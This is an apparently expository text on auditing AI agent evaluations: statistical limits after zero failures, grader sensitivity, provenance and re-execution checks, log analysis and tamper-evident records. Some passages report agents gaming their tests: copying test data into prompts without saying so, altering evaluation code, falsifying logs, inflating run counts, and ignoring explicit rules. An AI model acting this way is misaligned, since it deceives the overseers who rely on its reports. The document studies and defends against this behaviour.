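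*From Evidence to Action* (2026), a study of how agents fail when they use tools, states that it does not treat unscored runs as refusals or as successful decisions not to act. In its additional experiments, it scored 2,062 of 2,073 planned runs. With so few missing, a reader can assume that all 11 missing runs failed, which would add about half a percentage point to the failure rate. The same assumption about the shop's 120 missing runs gives a failure rate of 40%.

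That worst case is unlikely, but the missing runs may well differ from the valid ones. Long conversations are more likely to hit a server failure, and they also give the assistant more chances to leak. If the missing runs were longer, the 180 valid runs are the easier ones, and no formula based on them alone can correct for the difference.

It isn't always clear whether the harness or the agent caused a crash. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) describes running one Claude model on Terminal-Bench 2.0 under six limits on memory and processing power. Going from the strictest limit to none cut infrastructure errors from 5.8% of tasks to 0.5% and raised the model's score by 6 points. Tripling the strictest limit cut the errors to 2.1% without clearly changing the score, because most of the crashed attempts would have failed anyway. Above that level,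 the score rose faster than the errors fell, because the extra memory let the model use methods that had been impossible with less.

An evaluator can't correct a score by adding the crashed runs back as passes. *Accelerate Bench* counts running out of memory as the agent's failure, while Anthropic counted many similar crashes as infrastructure errors. Either choice is defensible if the evaluator reports the memory limit and the rule for counting crashes.

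### The upper limit after zero failures

Once the account gives the number of valid runs, *n*, a reader can work out how high the true failure rate could be. The calculation is the one behind the limit in the shop's first report, with *n* in place of 600 and *p* again standing for the leak rate:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

For small *p*, the logarithm of 1 − *p* is close to −*p*, and the logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.0. This gives

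*p* ≈ 3/*n*.

Statisticians call this the rule of three. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes its use in drug safety, where it gives an upper limit on the likely rate of a side effect that no trial participant had. For the shop, 300 runs would give a limit of 1.0%, but the 180 valid runs give 1.7%.

Both figures assume that the grader catches every leak. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, recommends asking how thoroughly a study looked for side effects as well as how many patients it followed. The thoroughness can go into the formula. Let *s* be the detector's sensitivity, the share of real failures that it catches. The chance that a run contains a leak and the grader finds it is *s* × *p*, so

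(1 − *sp*)^*n* = 0.05, and *p* ≈ 3/(*sn*).

With *n* = 180 and *s* = 0.8, the limit is 3/144, or 2.1%. This is about twice what the agent would report if it used the planned number of runs and assumed a perfect grader.

The sensitivity is itself an estimate. Suppose the 0.8 comes from planting 20 leaks, of which the grader caught 16. The exact 95% confidence interval for 16 out of 20 runs from 56.3% to 94.3%, so the limit on the leak rate could reasonably be anywhere from 1.8% to 3.0%:

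| Runs used | Sensitivity | Upper limit on the leak rate |
|---|---|---|
| 300 planned | 100%, assumed | 1.0% |
| 180 valid | 100%, assumed | 1.7% |
| 180 valid | 80%, best estimate | 2.1% |
| 180 valid | 56.3%, low end of the interval | 3.0% |

A limit that holds with 95% confidence overall has to account for chance in both the runs and the planted leaks. One simple method is to use 97.5% confidence for each, which raises the 3.0 in the numerator to 3.69 and gives a limit of 3.69/(0.563 × 180), or about 3.6%. Planting more leaks would lower the limit. If the grader caught 80 out of 100, the low end of its sensitivity would be 71%, and the last row of the table would fall from 3.0% to 2.4%.

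The formula also assumes that the runs are independent. If the 180 conversations are 60 opening messages tried three times each, and the assistant responds to a given opening the same way every time, there are only 60 independent tests. The limit is then 3/(0.8 × 60), or 6.3%. The correct limit probably lies between 2.1% and 6.3%. It applies only to the kind of request the testing agent thought of, which may not be what customers ask.

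If a report of no failures gives no upper limit on the failure rate, weaker tests look better. An assistant that leaks in 1% of conversations has a 74% chance of a clean result in 30 runs, even with a perfect grader. In 300 runs, the chance is 5%. In 180 valid runs with a grader that catches 80% of leaks, it is 24%. A developer who wants to report "no leaks" can therefore improve the odds by testing less. Pawel, Heyard and colleagues (2024), in *Replication of null results*, found the same problem in science. Some large projects had counted a replication as successful if neither the original study nor the repeat found a significant effect, and researchers can almost always get that result by using a small enough sample.

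### Planted faults and broken builds

To measure sensitivity, the shop needs positive controls. It can give the grader 20 transcripts that contain leaks, which tests only the grader. It can also replace the assistant with a version that hands out records freely, which tests the lookup tool, the harness and the grader together. If the tool's password has expired, this version will have no records to hand out, and the shop will know from the result of zero leaks that the test is broken.

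The shop also needs some clean transcripts, because a grader that flags everything would catch all 20 leaks. One of Strike's detectors raised a false alarm when it reported that the agent had left 92% of a target untested. The true figure was 5%. The detector had not counted traffic from the browser, the agent's main tool.

In a test of skill, the control is a known correct solution, which should pass. Buchanan and colleagues reran the reference solutions for Terminal-Bench 2.0 as part of an audit that also used AI agents and human reviewers. They found defects in 28 of the 89 tasks. Of those 28, 43% depended on something outside the benchmark, such as a software package or a website, that had changed since the benchmark's release. A model that fails such a task may have done nothing wrong. Repairing the benchmark raised some scores by more than 10 percentage points.

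Software engineers can plant faults automatically, a technique called mutation testing. A program makes many copies of the software, each with one small change, such as "greater than" replaced by "greater than or equal to", and runs the tests on every copy. The share of copies that fail at least one test measures the tests' sensitivity, but imperfectly, because some changes don't affect what the software does and no test could catch them.

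Another method is to bring back real bugs. *Before You Scale AI-Written Testing* describes a company's evaluation of AI-written tests on its own product. The company took bugs that it had already fixed, restored them one at a time, and ran the same tests on the repaired build and on the build with the bug. Each test had one of four outcomes:

| Repaired build | Build with the bug | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
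| Pass | Fail | The test detects the bug, provided that it failed for the expected reason. |
| Pass | Pass | The test misses the bug, or checks something that the bug does not affect. |
| Fail | Fail | The test is broken, or it has found a different bug that both builds share. |
| Fail | Pass | The test may treat the broken behaviour as correct. |

The agents wrote two test suites for one feature, one with 20 tests and the other with five. Both looked professional and passed on the repaired build, but only one caught the restored bug. The other missed it because it followed detailed specifications and checked an output that the bug did not affect. Following those specifications also exposed two real bugs that the company did not know about, so tests that miss a restored bug can still be useful. The evaluation covered only two features of one product and used one model, so it shows that such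 failures happen but not how often.

### Why a planted fault may be easier to catch

Testers can plant only the faults they have thought of, and they have usually built the detector with the same faults in mind. If the shop's testing agent writes both the grading script and the 20 leaks, the leaks will probably contain full names and addresses, because the script searches for those. The assistant's real leaks might only hint at this information, and the script could miss them.

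In the case of Strike's missing browser, for example, the old detector searched for error messages from the command line, but the agent started the browser through a software library, which produced no such message. The detector caught 21% of the 66 real cases, but it would have scored perfectly if the company had tested it by planting a command-line error.

Restored bugs are more realistic, but they tend to be the visible ones, because somebody must have noticed each bug to fix it. The company in *Before You Scale AI-Written Testing* also discarded about half of its candidates because restoring them didn't change the product's behaviour. A bug with no effect can't test anything, but this filter might also remove bugs that appear only in unusual circumstances. The remaining bugs still varied in difficulty, and every group of tests caught one that was two commands from the start.

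A planted fault can also be harder to detect than a natural one if the testers make it subtle, as in the proof task of OverclaimBench. Still, it is safer to treat a sensitivity measured on planted faults as optimistic and to report it separately for each kind of fault. The shop's 16 detections out of 20 might be all ten full addresses and six of the ten paraphrases. If real leaks are mostly paraphrases, the relevant sensitivity is 60%, and the limit on the leak rate rises from 2.1% to 2.8%.

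### A negative result from a laboratory

Some negative results come from comparing two groups that did about equally well. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models help beginners do the laboratory work involved in making a virus. They randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to two groups. In one, 76 people could use the internet, and in the other, 77 could also use the leading mid-2025 models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Participants worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks.

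The main outcome was success at all three core tasks, which were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four of the 77 people with language models succeeded (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%).

The trial therefore detected no benefit from the models, but it did not rule one out. The ratio of the two success rates was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the models could have cut the success rate by three quarters or multiplied it by more than two and a half. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without the models and 40.4% with them. Far fewer people succeeded, and the researchers calculated afterwards that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. *Saying 'no' with confidence* (Halsey, 2025) cites an estimate that around half of scientific papers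 wrongly present a non-significant result as evidence of no effect.

A second analysis combined all five of the trial's tasks in one statistical model. It estimated that access to language models made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62 and an 85.5% probability of some benefit. (The two intervals end at the same number by coincidence.) How much weight this deserves depends partly on when the researchers chose the analysis:

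| Decision | When the researchers made it |
|---|---|
| Main outcome: success at all three core tasks | Before the trial |
| A different significance test, better suited to small counts | After the trial began, before they knew who was in which group |
| A lower threshold for success at producing the virus | After the trial ended, before they knew who was in which group |
| The combined model that gave 1.42 | After seeing the results |

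Lowering the threshold would normally be suspicious, because it changed what counted as success on the main outcome. The researchers explained that they had supplied too little DNA for the original target, and they matched the new one to what their own staff could achieve. They did not yet know the group assignments, so they could not have picked a threshold to favour one group. The combined model lacked this protection, and the researchers label it as post hoc, though they report that alternative models gave similar overall estimates. Its estimate of 1.42 is a good reason for another trial but weaker evidence than a registered result.

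The public summary from Active Site, the organisation that ran the trial, does not make this distinction clear. *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* gives the main result and then a best estimate of between 0.69 and 2.4 times. That range matches the combined model's interval for the core tasks and is narrower than the interval from the registered comparison. The summary does not mention that the model came later.

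The trial also shows how much exclusions can matter. Twenty-five people left early or missed too many sessions, and the main analysis counted them as not completing the tasks. In that analysis, 68.8% of the group with language models succeeded at growing cells, against 55.3% of the other group (*p* = 0.059, just short of the usual 0.05 threshold for significance). Without those 25 people, the figures are 79.7% and 62.5% (*p* = 0.025), so a report that gave only this second analysis would have shown a significant benefit. The researchers had specified both analyses in advance and had named the one that included everybody as primary.

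### What the trial rules out

A negative result is informative if it excludes an effect that people had good reason to expect. Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 77 experts and experienced forecasters before the results were known (*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*). The respondents' median predictions were success rates of 12% without language models and 27% with them, a rise of 15 percentage points.

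The trial's counts give a 95% interval of roughly −10 to +7 points for the difference, so a 15-point rise is very unlikely for these participants, tasks and models. A doubling is still possible, because doubling a rate of 6.6% adds 6.6 points, which is within the interval.

Halsey recommends an equivalence test for such cases. The researchers state in advance the smallest effect that would matter, and claim no meaningful effect only if the data rule out an effect that large. This trial would support that claim if the threshold were 15 points, but would be inconclusive if it were a twofold increase. The registered analysis tested only for a benefit, so readers have to choose the threshold themselves. The forecasts are a reasonable choice because they were made before the results.

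Of the 65 forecasters who answered a second survey, 26 lowered their estimate of the risk of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it.

The result also doesn't carry over to other kinds of biological work. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), access to language models raised beginners' accuracy on computer-based questions and problems from about 5% to over 17%. Both findings can be true, since knowing the right step is different from carrying it out with living cells. In a post published by METR (2026), one of the laboratory trial's researchers warns that the trial may underestimate what the models could do in real use, because many participants may have been slow to learn how to use them. For example, 40% of those with access never uploaded an image, although a photograph of a failed experiment might have helped the model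 find the problem.

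## Checking a report against raw artifacts

A finished report usually doesn't reveal a misattributed number or an unreported run, so anyone looking for these problems needs the files behind it. Luo and colleagues measured how much the files help. For each of four faults, they assembled 200 examples based on the work of their two AI scientist systems, half with the fault and half without. A language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, then judged whether each example had the fault, given either the paper alone or the paper with its logs and code.

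| Fault | Found, paper alone | False alarms, paper alone | Found, with logs and code | False alarms, with logs and code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Badly chosen benchmark | 67% | 52% | 87% | 42% |
| Test data leaked into training | 47% | 56% | 83% | 22% |
| Misused metric | 42% | 44% | 76% | 29% |
| Post-hoc selection | 32% | 25% | 67% | 27% |

The model was right 51.4% of the time with the paper alone, about the same as chance, and 74.0% of the time with the logs and code. The experiment does not separate the effect of the logs from that of the code. The systems rarely or never leaked test data or misused metrics on their own, so the researchers planted these faults. To plant leakage, they changed the code and edited the logs to match.

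An accuracy of 74% is less useful than it sounds when faults are uncommon. If one report in ten had a fault, an auditor with these average rates would flag about 35 of every 100 reports, and only eight of those would be faulty. Such an auditor can help decide which reports a person should read first, but not which ones to reject.

### Five checks, from cheap to expensive

Checks that compare a report with the work behind it differ in how much of that work they test:

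1. **Internal consistency:** do the report's numbers agree with one another?
2. **Presence:** does each number appear somewhere in the run's files?
3. **Provenance:** does the number come from the run, system and metric that the report names?
4. **Re-execution:** does the code produce the number again?
5. **Fresh replication:** does a new test of the same claim give a similar result?

Checking a report's internal consistency requires only the report. Alfaqeeh and colleagues describe two tools from psychology that do this. Statcheck recalculates *p*-values from the other statistics in a paper. When researchers used it to check about a quarter of a million *p*-values, around half of the papers had at least one that didn't match the recalculated value. The GRIM test detects impossible averages. For example, if 20 customers rate the shop's assistant from 1 to 5 in whole numbers, the agent can't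 correctly report a mean of 4.13, because the ratings would have to add up to 82.6. With 100 or more ratings, every mean with two decimal places is possible, so the test can't detect an error.

Consistency checks miss any error that leaves the arithmetic correct. The report in which the agent wrote up 410 runs as 600 would pass, because zero leaks in 600 runs is a leak rate of 0%.

Searching the files for each reported number barely helps with agent-written papers, because misattributed numbers are in the files too. The search rejected only three of the 211 reported results that Alfaqeeh and colleagues labelled by hand. It would work better on a small project. If the shop's results file held only 30 numbers, an invented leak rate of 1.37% would probably not be among them.

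### Tracing a number to its source

The provenance checker that Alfaqeeh and colleagues built compares words as well as numbers. It uses no language model and works as follows:

1. It extracts every number with a decimal point, a percent sign or an exponent from the paper, together with the words around it. In a table, these are the row label, the column header and the caption.
2. It searches only result files that a program wrote. The paper, the code and the agent's notes don't count, because an agent can write a number there without running anything.
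3. For every file entry that rounds to the reported number, it compares the words around the number with those that identify the entry, such as the file's path and the name of the field.
4. It repeats the comparison for up to ten decoys, which are wrong values close to the real one. For 0.4583, the decoys run from 0.4573 to 0.4593.
5. It certifies the number if the best matching entry scores at least 0.12 and no decoy scores as high.

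If *C* is the set of words around the number in the paper and *E* the set that identifies the entry, the score is

|*C* ∩ *E*| / √(|*C* ∪ *E*| × |*C*|).

Suppose the paper gives nine relevant words, the entry has four, and they share three. There are ten different words in all, so the score is 3/√(10 × 9), or about 0.32. An entry with a long, generic description scores lower because it adds words that the paper doesn't use.

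One paper reported a "half-chain entropy" of 0.8749 bits. The checker found 0.87487 in a field called "half_chain_entropy_bits", gave the match a score of 0.38 and certified the number. Another paper reported a result of 0.1000, which matched 24 entries. The highest-scoring match was a configuration setting, with a score of 0.11, so the checker did not certify the result. The human annotators agreed with both decisions.

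The decoys make the checker less likely to certify a wrong value by coincidence. With them, it certified 1.3% of a set of deliberately wrong values, compared with the 18.9% it would have certified otherwise.

The results for the 211 labelled numbers were:

| | Supported, according to the annotators | Unsupported |
|---|---|---|
| Certified | 78 | 7 |
| Not certified | 80 | 46 |

A certificate is therefore strong evidence, since 78 of the 85 certified numbers (92%) came from the right source. But the checker certifies only about a quarter of the numbers in a typical paper from the benchmark. (The table has a higher share because the researchers deliberately sampled more certified numbers.)

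Most of the numbers that the checker failed to certify were properly supported, as the bottom row shows, so "not verified" does not mean that the agent invented the number. The researchers examined 37 of these misses and found three causes. In 13 cases, the checker found the right entry but scored it just below the threshold, typically because the sentence contained several numbers. In six, the files held a dense grid of similar results, so the decoys scored as well as the real value. In the other 18, a different entry scored higher than the right one.

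Language models make different mistakes from the checker. The researchers gave Claude Opus 5.5 the same excerpts the annotators had seen. It accepted 95% of the supported numbers, but also 19 of the 53 unsupported ones, compared with seven for the checker. Among the numbers the researchers had not used for tuning, both methods accepted 52, of which 51 were supported. The researchers recommend letting the checker certify what it can and using a language model to sort the rest for human review.

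Checking every number can also change the assessment of an agent. The benchmark's LLM judge gave Opus 5.5's papers high marks for integrity, but the checker certified only 14% of their numbers. The judge had about 2.4 criteria per paper for tracing numbers, so it may have examined only a few headline figures that were correct. Alfaqeeh and colleagues consider this a hypothesis because they labeled too few of Opus 5.5's numbers to test it.

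### When every file contains the same error

Provenance checks rely on the result files being correct. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (Dong, 2026) tests what happens when they are not. The study evaluates CrossAudit, which checks model-written work with fixed rules and then has a language model audit it.

Dong took 74 correct solutions to scientific programming problems and built a small package for each. The package contained the program, its input, a run log, a results file that cited the log, and a report that listed the source of each number. Dong then made a faulty copy of every package. In 49 copies, the report, the results file and the log did not fully match. In the other 25, the same wrong number appeared in all three, off by either 5% or a factor of a thousand.

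The fixed rules caught all 49 inconsistent packages and none of the 25 consistent fabrications. Both results are expected, because the rules were written to find these particular disagreements between files, and a consistent fabrication contains none.

The model auditor flagged 23 of the 25 fabrications, usually by working out the answer from the code. In one case it calculated that a quantity should be 1 where the report gave 1,000. Two of the 23 flags rested on faulty calculations. The auditor also flagged 12 of the 74 packages that Dong had meant to be correct. Eight of these flags were for real mistakes Dong had made in building the packages, such as a unit label that contradicted the documentation, and the other four were wrong. The false-alarm rate was 16% if all 12 flags are counted and 5% if only the four wrong ones are.

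These programs were small enough for a model to calculate the result by hand, which it could not do for a simulation that takes a day to run. The auditor also did poorly when it had to compare many rows. In a related experiment on tables of scientific data, it found none of the 20 tables with duplicated rows and none of the 20 in which Dong had shuffled the column to be predicted. Models produced all the ratings, and no human checked them.

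The wording of the auditor's task also affects its results. When Dong asked the auditor to review one step of a larger program but opened the task with the whole problem, it flagged 68.7% of the correct programs over eight readings. Some of its objections were that the step did not solve the whole problem. Rewording the task around the step reduced false alarms to 36.0%, but it also reduced the share of faulty programs caught from 87.7% to 72.8%. An auditor's detection rate is therefore hard to interpret without its false-alarm rate and its instructions.

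### Running the code again

Re-execution can expose a consistent fabrication because it produces a new result instead of relying on the old log. In Dong's study, re-execution missed four faults, all in outputs so close to zero that the comparison program treated the errors as rounding.

*Beyond the Text* (Shen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes ReAgent, a system that checks a report by reading and running the code. It extracts the report's claims, including the method, data, settings and results, then finds the code that should implement each claim and compares the two. For claims about results, one agent plans an experiment, and another installs the software and runs the experiment. The agents may fix obstacles such as a wrong file path, but may not change the method. ReAgent labels each result as matched, mismatched, blocked or not reproduced.

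The researchers tried it on the output of AutoSOTA, an automated research system that had released 188 repositories of reports, code and results. They first excluded 92 repositories as unverifiable rather than inconsistent, because 79 lacked data or a trained model, ten lacked the code and three lacked the report.

They audited the other 96 repositories by hand, using language models to suggest possible problems, and found that 28 had at least one mismatch between the report and the code. The most common was an algorithm that differed substantially from its description (ten repositories), followed by leaked test data or labels (seven). In one repository, the report credited one technique with reducing an error from 0.1829 to 0.1539, but the code used a different one.

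Running the code reproduced the reported numbers in 33 repositories, but in eight of those the code did not match the report. Re-execution alone would have passed all eight, because it checks only whether the code produces the reported numbers, not whether it follows the method described. ReAgent caught seven of the eight by comparing the report's text with the code. Re-execution therefore does not replace that comparison, despite requiring more resources.

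ReAgent reached the right verdict on both the code and the results for 70.8% of the repositories, compared with 35.4% for OpenAI's Codex, a general coding agent. On the code alone, its accuracy was 78.1%, not far above the 70.8% (68 of 96) that an auditor would get by calling every repository consistent. The published rates imply that ReAgent flagged 39 repositories as inconsistent and was right about 23 of them. They also imply that an auditor adapted from the work of Luo and colleagues flagged 94 of the 96. That auditor caught every inconsistent repository, but a person would still have to check nearly all of them.

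A failed re-execution is harder to interpret than a successful one. In one case, ReAgent obtained an image-quality score of 30.66 instead of the reported 32.24. The file that should have contained the trained model was a web page, so ReAgent could run only the last stage. It labelled the result "blocked" because the missing file was not evidence against the reported score.

The agent doing the checking may also be at fault. Huang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Can Coding Agents Reproduce Findings in Computational Materials Science?*, asked agents to reproduce 85 claims from ten published papers without seeing the guidance that the papers' original authors had supplied for reproducing the results. The best agent succeeded on only 53% of the claims. Agents did worst when they had to reconstruct the method from a paper's text.

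Suppose 80 of 100 reports are sound, and an agent reproduces 53% of the sound ones and none of the others. It will fail to reproduce about 58 reports, and about 38 of those are sound, so a report that it fails to reproduce once is still more likely to be sound than not.

The checker should also disclose any repairs it made, because a large enough repair turns the re-execution into a different experiment. Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-Based Software Artifact Evaluation*, grade repairs on a five-step scale, from following the instructions as written, through installing missing software and fixing paths, to changing the algorithm or the core data processing, which invalidates the check. They also do not count precomputed results as evidence that the software works. Their agent agreed with human verdicts on 60 research artifacts about 71% of the time. People also need clear criteria.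 When two of the researchers applied draft rules to 24 artifacts, they agreed on the final verdict for only 54%.

### A new test of the same claim

Re-execution repeats the mistakes in the original code. If the shop's grading script misses paraphrased addresses, it will miss them again. In a fresh replication, another tester starts from the claim and the declared conditions, writes new customer messages and a new grader, and runs the test. This can reveal a faulty script, a set of unusually easy questions or a lucky result.

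The new result will differ somewhat by chance. With 400 questions and a true accuracy of 70%, the difference between two independent scores has a standard error of

√(2 × 0.70 × 0.30 / 400) ≈ 3.2 percentage points,

so two honest tests can easily differ by six points. If the first agent reported the best of ten runs, its expected score was 73.5%, only 3.5 points above the expected score of a fresh run. One repeat of the same size would usually be too small to expose the selection, while the logs would show all ten runs.

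A replication can also confirm a report that nobody should have trusted. An agent that ran no tests and guessed "no leaks" would look accurate if the assistant does not leak information. And if the new tester uses the same lookup tool with the same expired password, both tests will find no leaks because the lookups failed.

### Reading the logs for what the report omits

The checks above start from a claim in the report, so they can't find a claim that the agent left out. Log analysis starts from the run instead. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) argues that evaluators should systematically analyse an agent's inputs, actions and outputs, because this can diagnose problems with an evaluation's validity. The log should include what the grader received, its scoring instructions and its decision. In the shop's test, this would show that the LLM judge had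 refused to grade some conversations and that a script had counted the refusals as "no leak".

The paper gives special weight to the agent's written reasoning, which can show an intention before the agent acts on it. This helps identify suspicious runs, but Anthropic's experience with Mythos 5 is a reason not to treat the reasoning as a reliable account of what the model believed.

A log is also hard to interpret without knowing what the agent had been told. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026) recommends first deciding the purpose of the analysis, such as checking whether the evaluation worked as intended. In its example, a run of Cybench, the researchers recorded two things before interpreting the logs. The agents had a command line and Python in an isolated environment, and their instructions described cybersecurity tasks without explicitly mentioning an evaluation.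 Whether an agent breaks a rule by looking up a published solution depends on which version of the test it was given.

Evaluators should read the logs of successes as well as failures. If they investigate only disappointing scores, they will fix the faults that lowered scores and miss the ones that raised them.

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of what logs add to a finished paper. It describes the study of two rejected papers that R&D World reported. In a "shadow evaluation", an agent works on the central question of a good but unpublished paper, and that paper's authors grade the result. Agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 for model use and additional computing credits for each of two papers. They completed the engineering without help, but the graders gave the agents' papers overall scores of 2 and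 1 out of 6.

The records of the runs helped to explain why:

- Both agents spent less than half of their model budget, although they could monitor their spending and had instructions encouraging them to use the rest.
- Both abandoned their most ambitious aims within ten hours and never fundamentally changed their approach afterwards.
- They sent drafts to AI reviewers through dozens of rounds of revision. The agents' own reviews never once recommended acceptance, and the agents responded by adding caveats to their existing findings.
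- They ignored explicit rules about how long to explore, how often to seek reviews and how long the paper could be.

The logs show that the agents added caveats instead of fixing the research design, even though they had time and money left. A reader who saw only the papers might take those caveats as a sign of care. A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software had nearly all the same problems. The study still covers only two research questions, and the graders knew that an AI had written the papers.

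### What makes a record trustworthy

All these methods depend on the record being genuine. METR reported in August 2026 that agents have falsified such records. Luo and colleagues needed only permission to change the files to edit logs so that they matched the faults the team had planted.

The most important protection is to save the record where the system under test can't alter it. In the shop's test, the harness should save transcripts to storage that neither the assistant nor the testing agent can write to. It's even better to have the customer database keep its own log of searches, which a script can compare with the tool calls in the transcripts. A fake tool call would appear in a transcript but not in the database's log.

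A cryptographic hash, the kind of fingerprint that can date a preregistration, can reveal later changes. It is a short string calculated from a file, and changing even one character of the file produces a different string. To protect a series of records, the harness can chain the hashes. If *r*ₖ is the record of run *k* and *H* is the hash function, then

*h*ₖ = *H*(*h*ₖ₋₁, *r*ₖ).

Each hash depends on every earlier record. If somebody edits or deletes run 37, the recalculated hash for run 600 will no longer match the original. The evaluator has to give the original final hash to an outside party, since anyone who controls both the records and the hashes can recalculate the whole chain.

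CrossAudit uses hashes in a similar way. When work passes an audit, the system issues a receipt that ties the verdict to the exact version of the files, the version of the rules and a digest of the findings. It also logs each call to a model with a hash of the prompt. Dong's design lets a reader recompute the digest from the recorded evidence. But a hash shows only that a record has not changed since the hash was calculated, so a log that contained a false number from the start would still have a valid hash.

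An outside timestamp on the final hash shows that the record existed by a certain time, but not that it is recent, so the agent could submit an old run as a new one. To prevent this, the outside party can issue a random number just before the test and require the harness to include it in the first entry. Nobody could have known the number earlier, so the number and the timestamp together show that the record was made between the time the number was issued and the time of the timestamp. They don't show how many other runs took place.

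A reader may also distrust the evaluator who operates the harness. Attested execution addresses this with special hardware. The processor isolates a program, computes a hash of the code it has loaded, and signs that hash with a key that the operator can't extract. The reader checks the signature and compares the hash with that of the published harness. If the hashes match, the reader knows which harness ran. The match doesn't prove that the harness was well designed, and the attestation doesn't cover a model running on another company's server.

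### The cost of keeping and sharing records

Raw artifacts can be too large to check. Alfaqeeh and colleagues tried to run their checker on all 135 papers in the benchmark, but it failed on 33. The files exceeded a 10 GB storage limit in 16 cases, the checker ran out of time in 15, and it failed for other reasons in two. The excluded papers had the largest files, so the results may not apply to the longest and most complicated projects.

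Human review also takes a lot of work. Wu and colleagues note that the EuroSys 2025 conference needed 98 committee members to evaluate research artifacts, and that reviewers usually take only one to three each. Reviewing a random sample can reduce the work. If 5% of the shop's transcripts contain a fault that a reader would recognise, the chance of finding at least one in a random sample of 60 is 1 − 0.95^60, or about 95%. The outside party should choose the sample after receiving the final hash, so the agent can't edit the transcripts that the auditor will read.

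Privacy is harder to deal with. The shop can freely publish conversations about 500 fictitious customers, but its test of returns questions used real enquiries. Removing every name and address would protect the customers, but in a leak test it would also remove the evidence, because a reader could no longer tell whose address the assistant had disclosed. Replacing each customer's details with a consistent label, such as "address of customer 212", keeps the evidence while hiding the person. Code needs similar care, since Shen and colleagues found exposed credentials in the AutoSOTA repositories, although this was one of the less common problems.

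Publishing transcripts reveals the test's questions and answers, which later models may train on or find online, as GPT-5 did with the Cybench solutions. Sometimes the material also belongs to somebody else. Kirgis and colleagues withheld the detailed logs for one of their two projects because the original paper was still unpublished. An evaluator in this position can show the full record to an auditor in confidence, publish its hash, and release the files once the test is no longer in use.

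### Whether automated work is easier to audit

An agent's work is arguably easier to audit than a person's, because a harness can save each command, result and draft, while a human analyst rarely records every analysis they tried and abandoned. Alfaqeeh and colleagues point out that conventional publishing does not make a run's outputs available, so older tools could check only whether a paper's numbers agreed with one another. Investigators can also restart a model, unlike a person, from the middle of a transcript and change one piece of evidence, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5.

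One advantage of human work is that a reader can ask the analyst what happened. An agent can answer questions too, but unless it still has the full record, it may have to reconstruct its reasons from the finished report.

The argument also depends on somebody saving the record and releasing it. Nearly half of the AutoSOTA repositories lacked something an auditor needed, even though software had produced all of them. How an agent saves its results also matters. The provenance checker certified 76% of the numbers in papers by GPT-6 Astra and 63% of those by GPT-5.6 Sol, but only 8% to 17% for the other seven agents. In the labelled sample, the checker recognised about half of the properly supported numbers both for Sol and for the other agents combined, so the gap is not simply due to the checker reading OpenAI's files better.

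An evaluator can easily trace numbers that the agent saved under descriptive names, but has no way to trace those it calculated while writing and never saved. Before the test begins, the evaluator can make the audit easier by requiring the agent to save every figure it reports in a file that names the system, run and metric.

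## Independence from the system being tested

A developer can design, run and pay for a test and still produce a sealed, time-stamped record of it. Suppose the company that built the shop's assistant hires an outside firm for the next leak test, and the firm's report calls the test "independent". The word covers at least seven jobs, and the firm does only some of them:

| Job | Who does it | What could go wrong |
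|---|---|---|
| Setting the pass criterion | Testing firm | The firm may misunderstand what the shop considers private. |
| Controlling the harness | Developer | It could switch off the assistant's follow-up emails during the test. |
| Grading | The language model behind the assistant | It may overlook mistakes that it would make itself. |
| Keeping the records | Developer | It could hand over only the clean transcripts. |
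| Writing the report | Testing firm | The firm can describe only what the developer showed it. |
| Paying | Developer | The firm may soften its findings to keep a client. |
| Deciding on publication | Developer | The manager may never see a bad result. |

The firm could do both of its jobs honestly and still mislead the manager. Some of the other five matter more than the rest. If the developer only pays for the evaluation, a sceptical reader can still check the conclusion against the records, but not if the developer also keeps the only copy of them.

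### When an agent can reach its own test

An agent assigned to improve a product often works in the same folder as the product's test, so it can raise the score without improving the product.

A developer had a small spam classifier, which consisted of a prompt and a few example messages. It scored about 75% on its test set, so the developer asked a coding assistant to add new and more varied examples. The assistant copied messages from the test set into the prompt. Because the prompt then contained some of the test answers, a higher score would not have shown that the classifier could recognise new spam.

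The developer then gave the same task to four models, 20 times each. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 5 never copied a test message, while Gemini 2.5 Pro did so in 11 runs and Qwen3-coder in 15. Gemini mentioned the copying in two of those 11 runs and Qwen3-coder in none. When the developer pointed out the problem, Gemini still kept test messages in one case and Qwen3-coder in four.

This was one task with few runs, and some of the models are old. A model that copies in 14% of runs would still have about a 5% chance of not copying in any of 20 runs. Sonnet 5 also wrote examples that closely followed the pattern of the test messages, which a search for exact copies would miss. The developer could avoid most of the problem by keeping the test messages where the assistant can't read them.

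Atinafu and Cohen (2026), in *RewardHackingAgents*, measured how well such barriers work. Their agents had to improve a machine-learning model, and could edit the code that calculated its score. The two defences were to lock the evaluation code and to block access to the test data during training. A scripted attacker tried to get around both, in 120 runs per setting with each of two language models:

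| Defence | Altered the score | Used the test data |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| Locked evaluation code | 0% | 100% |
| Blocked test data | 100% | 0% |
| Both | 0% | 0% |

Agents told only to improve the score, with no attack script, tried to change the evaluation in half of their runs but never tried to read the test data. Once the researchers locked the evaluation, none of the attempts affected the score. The lock made the median run 25% to 31% longer, mostly because these agents kept editing and rerunning their code. Both defences together added only about 2% to the running time of a control agent that made no edits.

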